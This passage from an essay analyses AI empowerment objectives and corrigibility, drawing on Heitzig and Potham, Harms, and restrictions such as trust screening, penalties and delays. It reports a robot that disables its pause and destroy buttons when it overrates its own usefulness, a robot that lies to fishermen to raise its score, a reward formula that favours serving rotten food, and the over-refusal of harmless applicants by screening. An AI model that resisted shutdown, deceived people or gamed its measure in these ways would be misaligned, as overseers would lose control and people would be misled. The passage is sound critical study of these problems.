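Here the robot is warier of harm to others than of self-harm only when there are several victims. With a single victim it is slightly less wary, because an attacker keeps her power and a person who harms herself doesn't. Inequality aversion doesn't reverse this. If the attacker has 16 outcomes and her one victim has four, the robot accepts a 0.055% risk that she will attack him but only a 0.044% risk that she will trap herself, because reducing someone from 16 outcomes to one adds more to the total shortfall than reducing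 someone from four to one. Although the formula gives extra weight to a person's last options, it doesn't give a weak person more protection against being reduced to one outcome.

Inequality aversion mainly affects who receives dangerous options. The robot gains little by adding options for someone who already has many, so it accepts very little risk from her. Any new option doubles the number available to a person with a single outcome, such as a prisoner in a locked cell, so the robot would accept ten times as much risk in giving him the weapon as in giving it to someone with four outcomes. If the new option could harm only him, the robot would offer it however likely he was to use it, because the formula assigns 0 bits both to being dead and to being alive with no choices.

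In practice, a capable robot could usually find a safe way to help the prisoner, such as teaching him a trade. The numbers matter when the only help available is dangerous, or when an option is both useful and dangerous, like a chemistry course. They also depend on γ_r and ξ. A larger γ_r makes the robot more cautious about permanent harm. A larger ξ gives it an even stronger reason to add options for people who have almost none, whatever those options are.

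### Pausing the robot and destroying it

Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that lets a person pause and restart it and one that lets her destroy it. Each working button adds 1 bit to her power because it gives her another yes-or-no choice. Destroying the robot is another option that permanently removes later choices, since she loses its help for good. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually let her pause it but not destroy it. It will also disable the pause button if it expects her to pause it too often or estimates that its help is too valuable to interrupt.

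In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γ_r is 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working if it expects her to have it paused less than about one step in eleven. The proof seems to contain a slip that makes the robot look more tolerant than it is. By their definitions, someone with I bits adds 2^(−ξηI) to the long-term sum, but the proof uses I^(−ξη), as if I were a number of options instead of a number of bits. With the definitions as they stand and ξη = 1, a robot whose help is worth d bits leaves the pause button working only if the expected chance p of being paused in a given step satisfies

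$$p \;<\; \frac{1}{\gamma_r\,(2^{d}-1)}$$

The robot always allows pausing when its help is worth 1 bit, which doubles her options. At 3 bits, it accepts being paused up to about 14% of the time. At 10 bits, the figure in the paper's example, it accepts being paused only up to about one step in a thousand. It would leave the destroy button working only if it expected her to use it less than about once in 400,000 steps.

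The correction makes Heitzig and Potham's result more worrying without changing its direction. The more useful the robot estimates it is, the less it allows people to stop it, and its tolerance falls exponentially with the number of bits. Because the robot makes this estimate itself, one that overrates its help will resist more. People most need a pause button when a robot's judgement has gone wrong, but in this example the robot considers only the help they would lose. Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot plan for a small chance of becoming random or hostile, which would probably give it a reason to keep both buttons working. How much this helped would depend on the probability the designer specified.

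### Untested predictions and the models behind them

The first version includes one experiment, in which a simulated person on a small grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that she could not open. The robot had no information about this goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This confirms that a robot can learn helpful behaviour from the formulas, at least when the world is small enough for it to keep a table of every situation. The experiment couldn't test inequality aversion or caution about misuse, because there was only one person on the grid and the robot had nothing dangerous to offer her.

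The later paper is purely theoretical. It leaves scalable methods and testing to a companion paper, and calls for an independent team to look for ways the whole approach could fail. Work on an agent's power over its own surroundings has moved to richer settings. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach situations where they could use many different skills, and report that in Crafter, a survival game, this led to behaviour such as building a house. Their method measures one agent's own abilities, but Heitzig and Potham's robot also has to predict what every person would do for each goal they might have, which is much harder to estimate at scale.

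Most of the results depend on that prediction. If people really use the trap in 2% of steps but the robot's model predicts 0.5%, the robot will offer it, because its limit is 0.74%. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, especially of human behaviour, leading to what they call "wishful thinking". For example, a robot would get a higher score if its model exaggerated how sensible people are, because the same options would then seem to give them more power.

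The list of possible goals can distort the score in a similar way. If it contains fifty kinds of tea and one kind of employment, a robot could score higher for stocking a kitchen than for helping someone find work. Heitzig and Potham suggest, as one alternative, dropping the separate list and treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But the first version rejected single states as too specific, partly because the measure would behave badly whenever the designer described the world in more detail. They also suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with weights that the robot learns by watching people. This could correct the imbalance between tea and jobs, but it would make the robot less goal-agnostic and bring back the risk of wrong guesses about what they want.

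Records of what people achieve could be used to check the robot's model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain a goal by chance. An observer can estimate both rates from logs, but the comparison requires knowing what each person was trying to do. The researchers also advise against using the result as a reward, because a system rewarded for its own measurement has an incentive to corrupt it.

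Heitzig and Potham also expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when the truth would leave them all with less power. It might tell every fisherman on a lake that the others will cut the nets of anyone who takes too much. Even if nobody would really do so, the lie could save the lake and leave each of them able to attain more goals. The score would improve, since C depends on what people attain and not on whether their beliefs are true. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot itself predicts. That would discourage the lie about the nets, but not a lie that the lake held fewer fish than it did.

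## Other ways to restrict empowerment, and who decides

Heitzig and Potham's objective combines misuse, self-harm and inequality into a single score, so the robot will accept some risk of each if it expects a large enough gain. Other proposals add separate restrictions on whom the AI serves, how far it may reduce people's power, which options it gives them, or whether it may act without permission.

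### Serving only designated people

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it supports this kind of correction. The proposal restricts empowerment to the principals, and the power they get to power over the AI. A corrigible robot would make sure that the resident could stop it, find out what it had done and undo its actions, but it wouldn't unlock doors just to give her access to more rooms.

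The word "singular" matters because an AI with another goal of its own, such as running a factory well, would have a reason to resist any correction that interfered with that goal. Under this proposal, the AI would run the factory only because a principal had ordered it to, and only for as long as the order stood.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains the idea through stories about an AI servant called Cora and her principal, Prince. When Prince orders Cora into a coma from which she may never wake, she obeys without arguing, because her reluctance might be a symptom of a flaw. Heitzig and Potham's robot would disable its pause button if it rated its own help highly enough, so Cora is much safer when the AI's judgement is faulty.

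Harms separates corrigibility from empowerment because an AI that maximised Prince's power could still override him. In one story, Prince gets drunk on Fridays, which makes him less able to correct Cora and may shorten his life. She could secretly give him a drug that removes his desire for alcohol. That would probably increase his power, and he might be glad afterwards, but it would let Cora decide what he wants. She therefore only offers him the drug, and drops the matter when he refuses.

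### A measure of power that went wrong

Harms also tried to write this down as mathematics. His measure of power isn't in bits. It compares how well things turn out when a person's orders fit a given set of wishes with how well they turn out when her orders fit some other set:

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,\,v'}\Big[\,v\big(f(v', a_v)\big) - v\big(f(v', a_{v'})\big)\Big]$$

Here v and v′ are two sets of wishes picked at random from a fixed list, a_v is the order that someone with wishes v would give, and f is the outcome that follows from her real wishes (v′ in both terms) and her order. The formula rates both outcomes by v. Because the list is fixed, the AI can't raise the score by making her real wishes more random, as it could with effective empowerment.

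In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her average meal is worth 44.5. If her orders had nothing to do with her tastes, it would be worth 13.3. Her power over her diet is the difference, about 31. Perfectly obedient servants would raise her power to about 57. If the servants ignore her orders and work out her favourite food from her body language, her power is zero, although she always eats what she likes. Harms's measure therefore captures control, whereas Heitzig and Potham's captures attainment. Their formula gave 2.9 bits to a passenger on a train she could neither stop nor leave, while Harms's would give her zero.

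A high score on this measure could still come from brainwashing, so Harms multiplied the gain in power by a number between 0 and 1 for how closely her values resemble those she would have if the AI did nothing. He admitted that this was crude, since it would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with her because she might change her mind. A reader added that the AI couldn't protect her from manipulation by other people either, because that protection would also change what her values would have been.

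Harms withdrew the formula a year later, after finding a worse fault in it. Suppose there are 100 dishes, and each person values one of them at 100, the rest at 0, and rotten food at −100. An obedient AI serves what a person orders. In the first term of the formula, she gets the dish that v favours, worth 100. In the second, she gets the dish that v′ favours, worth 1 on average. The AI's score is the difference, 99. Another AI can tell what she really wants, and serves her order when it doesn't match her wishes but rotten food when it does. The first term falls only to 98, because two random sets of wishes rarely match. The second falls to −100, because there the order always matches her wishes. This AI scores 198, twice as much as the obedient one. Real people mostly order what they want, so it would nearly always serve them rotten food.

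The problem arises because the formula subtracts a second term, as it does when an AI maximises one person's power minus another's. In both cases, the AI can raise its score by making an outcome worse. Deleting the second term removes this incentive but creates one to gather power. When an order was ambiguous, the AI would fall back on whatever people most commonly want, and since most goals are easier to reach with more power, it might gather power while waiting for clarification. Harms now treats the formula as a warning and would rather teach corrigibility through carefully chosen examples.

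Harms still thinks corrigibility is the least bad target for advanced AI, but when Wilbin interviewed him in October 2025, he said that no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested the idea in practice. He has also grown less confident about one of its main attractions, that an almost corrigible AI would help its developers repair its remaining flaws. Fixing a small flaw in behaviour may require a large change to the system, and the developers may run out of visible faults to fix before the AI is safe.

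### What it costs everyone else

The restriction does little to prevent misuse by the principals themselves. In Harms's stories, Prince orders Cora to kill a burglar. She warns him that he can't reverse the decision and suggests disabling the man instead, but obeys when he insists. She tells Prince about a pleasant drug that slowly makes people infertile, although she expects him to sell it and deny knowing about the infertility. She also discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers but doesn't mention it, because it wouldn't make him any money and she has no concern for the patients. Harms presents these as drawbacks. In *0. CAST*, the introduction to his online series, he accepts that a corrigible AI remains very vulnerable to misuse and says it should answer only to wise representatives. That leaves open who would choose them, and the AI would serve badly chosen representatives as faithfully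 as wise ones.

Having several principals gives some protection. If one wants Cora to mass-produce a new drug and the other forbids it, she refuses, because refusing has the smaller impact. Each principal therefore has something close to a veto over large undertakings, with the usual drawbacks of vetoes in a group. But the protection is incomplete. In one example, while Prince is asleep, his friend Harry, who is now also a principal, tells Cora to stop answering to Prince. She refuses. Harry then orders her to shut down so that he can alter her himself. She shouts to wake Prince and then shuts down, so Harry's coup can still succeed if Prince doesn't wake up.

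### Granting capabilities by trust

A designer can give ordinary help to everybody and dangerous help only to people who have earned trust, instead of choosing a few people to serve in everything. For example, a company whose model can find and exploit software flaws might let vetted security researchers use that ability and have the public version refuse. This is an access rule, not an empowerment objective, because it only determines who may use the model's existing abilities and gives the model no reason to increase its users' power.

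The company can loosen such a rule later, for instance once software makers have fixed the flaws the model found. But the rule doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions, however carefully the company chooses the model's users.

When dangerous people are rare, it is easy to underestimate how many harmless people a screening process will refuse. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a capability and 100 of them would misuse it. A good screening process catches 95% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the others. It therefore refuses 95 dangerous people and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 99% of those it refuses are harmless. The share of dangerous people falls from 1 in 1,000 among applicants to about 1 in 18,000 among those admitted. This is a large improvement, but it may still not be enough for access to something like a pathogen.

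### Forbidding losses

A baseline restriction lets the AI help anyone, so long as it doesn't push human power below some reference level. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which an AI pursues some other task but must never let its long-term score for human power decrease, or fall below its starting value. They warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. Power sometimes falls whatever the AI does. Suppose that two neighbours have 2 bits of power each, which Heitzig and Potham's formula aggregates to 1 bit, and one of them is becoming ill. Without the AI's help, his power will drop to 1 bit and the aggregate to 0.42. With help, his power will drop to 1.5 bits and the aggregate to 0.73. A rule against any decrease forbids both outcomes, so it gives the AI no guidance when the neighbour most needs help.

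The rule avoids this deadlock if it compares each action with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, because doing nothing is then always permitted. But this also permits the robot to stand by while he gets worse. A limit on the aggregate doesn't protect each individual, since one person's gain can offset another's loss. A separate floor for each person would protect bystanders more firmly than joint empowerment, which adds their power to the objective. But nearly everything an assistant does in a shared building, even booking a meeting room, slightly reduces somebody's power, so the designer would have to decide which losses are small enough to ignore.

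Earlier work on cautious AI used penalties instead of prohibitions. Heitzig and Potham cite two. Krakovna and others (2018) penalise an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Turner and others (2020) penalise it for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals other than its own. The AI then maximises

$$\text{reward for the task} - \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

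where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole, so a large enough λ makes it go round. In Turner's version, the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the AI from accumulating power for itself, something that Heitzig and Potham's own objective leaves uncounted.

Heitzig and Potham point out that both penalties measure losses from the AI's point of view, not a person's. If a tall robot tidies a wheelchair user's medicine onto a high shelf, the robot can still reach every state it could before, including the one with the medicine back on the table, and can still serve any goal that involves the medicine, but the user can't get to it at all. The penalties count damage to things that the AI and people both use, but they can miss losses that only a person suffers.

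Choosing the weight λ is also difficult. Turner and colleagues interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be, and the designer has to settle on that belief before the AI meets the situations in which the reward turns out to be wrong. A low λ allows the damage, while a high one stops the AI from making changes that people would welcome. For example, a high λ could stop the AI from putting a fence by a staircase, because the fence makes it harder to reach every state in which someone has jumped.

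### Excluding or delaying what can't be undone

A designer who wants to prevent traps could forbid the AI to offer options with permanent results. This rule targets the permanence that makes a trap dangerous, and it doesn't require judging anyone's character. It would exclude the poison on the shelf and the big net in the lake. It would also exclude help with having a child, emigrating or giving away an inheritance, which people value partly because they are commitments.

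It is also not obvious which option is irreversible. In another of Harms's stories, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. She blows it out because anyone can relight it later, whereas leaving it burning would permanently use up wax. Almost every action or failure to act uses up something for good, if only time. The designer therefore has to list the permanent changes that matter, which requires judging what is worth keeping.

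Delay is a milder restriction. Heitzig and Potham's robot already delays when it asks a person to confirm an order, and how many times it should ask depends on how often she makes mistakes. With the same discount factor as before, their formula gives no confirmations for someone who makes mistakes 0.5% of the time, one at 10% and two at 30%. At 49% it gives none again, because her confirmations are almost as unreliable as her orders and asking only wastes time.

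Asking someone to confirm a choice several times, a few seconds apart, catches slips of the finger, but catching an impulse takes a longer wait. Suppose that people who ask for a dangerous option on impulse still want it the next day 10% of the time, while people who have thought about it still want it 95% of the time. A one-day wait then prevents 90% of the impulsive uses and only 5% of the considered ones. The wait therefore helps to distinguish the addict from the mountaineer, which an AI can't do just by predicting how much power each will lose. The AI doesn't need a theory of rationality to use this method, because each person reconsiders their own earlier choice.

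A delay fails when the desire persists, as it often does in addiction, and it can do harm in an emergency. It is also nearly useless against someone planning an attack, who can just wait. Bystanders benefit only if somebody tells them what is coming and gives them a way to object.

### Offering instead of imposing

JenniferRM, the commenter who asked Cannell what his AI would do about someone who wanted to die after centuries of life, suggested a simple improvement. The AI should act like Clippy, the paperclip-shaped assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office, which asked users whether they wanted help with what they seemed to be doing. The AI would offer people power and let them accept or refuse it. She thought an advanced AI that acted on people without their permission would be morally bad.

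Asking for consent works well when people don't want the power they are offered. A player who is trying to land could turn down the hovering copilot, and parents could ignore advice about how many holidays they would miss by having a baby. The main drawback is the modest amount of time and attention that the questions take up, although someone who doesn't understand an offer may refuse something she would have valued.

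Asking recipients for consent can fail to reduce misuse, and can even raise the share of holders who are dangerous. It also leaves out the people whom recipients might harm. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 would misuse some capability. If the AI gives it to everyone, 1% of the holders are dangerous. If the AI only offers it, all 10 accept, but perhaps only a tenth of the other 990 do, because the rest have no use for it. There are still 10 dangerous holders, but they now make up about 9% of the total.

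The AI also chooses what to offer, when and in what words. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people's intentions are a poor safeguard because AI systems help to form them. They simulated simple learners who took recommendations from an AI that was truthful, did not coerce them and tried to serve their intentions. Even so, small random biases could grow until the learners considered fewer options. When the AI could affect values, it changed them drastically even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. These are toy simulations, and the learners lacked the friends, habits and rival advisers that people have. But the results give a reason to doubt that a series of freely accepted offers must leave someone with more choice. Mitelut and colleagues add that a person's feeling of being in control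 can also be manipulated, so she might not notice that she has less choice.

Their remedy is to make preserving people's long-term agency, meaning their capacity to control their own future, an objective separate from giving them what they intend. They would also set fixed limits on how much an AI may influence people's values. They accept that this could reduce economic benefits and that calculating the effects on everyone would be intractable. They conclude that AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge what preserves human agency, because people won't be able to foresee the effects of these systems' actions.

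### Who decides what counts as a trap

If a machine decides which choices are good for people's power, it treats those people much as a parent treats a child. An adult is right to pull a child out of the path of a car even if the child objects. But adults normally let one another take risks, including stupid ones, and better judgement alone doesn't entitle anybody to run someone else's life.

The main objection to every restriction that relies on someone applying a label is that whoever calls an option a trap, or a person untrustworthy, exercises power over the people affected. Researchers chose a goal-agnostic objective so that the AI wouldn't have to judge what people want or whether they ought to want it. The restrictions bring those judgements back, and a widely used AI could apply them everywhere at once and for a very long time. Before the American Civil War, several southern states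 made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, because slaveholders thought it dangerous. An AI that accepted that label would have denied enslaved people one of their main tools for contesting it.

A defender of restrictions can answer that an unrestricted objective also depends on judgements, even about how to count options. Cutting an apple into eight pieces gives someone more things to pick up but removes the choice of a whole apple, and the designer has to decide which matters. The philosopher Karl Popper described a related problem, the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates even movements that would abolish tolerance may lose its own. Similarly, an AI that aims to preserve everyone's power can't be neutral when one person is about to destroy another's, because standing back in effect favours the stronger person. The AI faces a version of this choice even with a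 single recipient, because people also limit their own future options, for example by taking on crippling debt.

The defender is right that every objective requires some judgement, but that doesn't justify any particular restriction. The argument is then about how much the person who decides can control, and whether anyone else can take that control back.

The most persuasive defence of a restriction is that it can be reversed. If the AI wrongly withholds a dangerous chemical, someone can still provide it next month, but if the AI wrongly supplies it, people may be dead by then. However, a restriction is reversible only if somebody has the power and the motive to lift it. The people it harms may have neither, especially if it limits education, communication or access to the AI itself. The argument therefore supports withholding particular weapons much better than withholding general abilities.

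General rules reduce the decision-maker's discretion. A rule against helping anyone make a pathogen more contagious applies equally to the designer's friends and enemies, and it doesn't require the AI to assess anyone's motives. It can also be public, so that people can argue about it. But rules are blunt. A ban on opioids also denies them to patients recovering from surgery, and any exception for these patients requires someone to decide who qualifies.

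People who think a decision about them was wrong can appeal, if the system allows it. Suppose that in the screening example an appeal process reverses 90% of the wrongful refusals and, by mistake, 20% of the correct ones. It restores access to 8,991 harmless people but also admits 19 additional dangerous people, raising the number of dangerous people with access from 5 to 24. For most capabilities, the benefit clearly outweighs the added risk. For the few where it doesn't, a rule that refuses everyone may be fairer than judging each applicant. An appeal also does little good if the same AI that made the decision hears it, which is a problem for the view that AI systems should do most of the judging.

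Harms's proposal puts people in charge of the AI, but it doesn't include a way to correct those people. Principals who wanted to stay in power could order a perfectly corrigible AI to help them do so. Human societies use elections, courts and fixed terms of office to deal with this problem, and no formula for empowerment replaces these institutions.

The objection is therefore strongest against private judgements about people that cannot be appealed, and weakest against public rules that cover a short list of catastrophic options. Such rules would let individuals decide for themselves about most everyday self-harm, and most small losses to bystanders would need some other remedy. The table compares how far each restriction would address the three dangers if it worked as intended, and shows who has to make the judgement.

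| Restriction | Misuse | Self-harm | Loss to bystanders | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only designated principals | Stops outsiders, not principals | Warns, then obeys | Little protection | Whoever appoints the principals |
| Grant capabilities by trust | Reduces it, at a cost to honest applicants | Little effect | Prevents only what misuse would have caused | The provider |
| Forbid a fall in aggregate power | Helps if the AI predicts the misuse | Helps if the AI predicts the harm | Partial, since others' gains can hide a loss | Whoever sets the measure and the floor |
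| Penalise lost reachability or attainable utility | Little effect | Little effect | Partial, and misses losses that the AI doesn't share | Whoever sets the baseline and λ |
| Exclude irreversible options | Stops permanent harm | Stops permanent harm | Temporary losses remain | Whoever lists the options |
| Delay and ask for confirmation | Stops impulses, not plans | Stops slips and passing urges | Helps only if they hear in time | Mostly the recipient |
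| Offer and let people accept | None | Stops only what people refuse | None unless the AI asks them too | The recipient, influenced by the AI |
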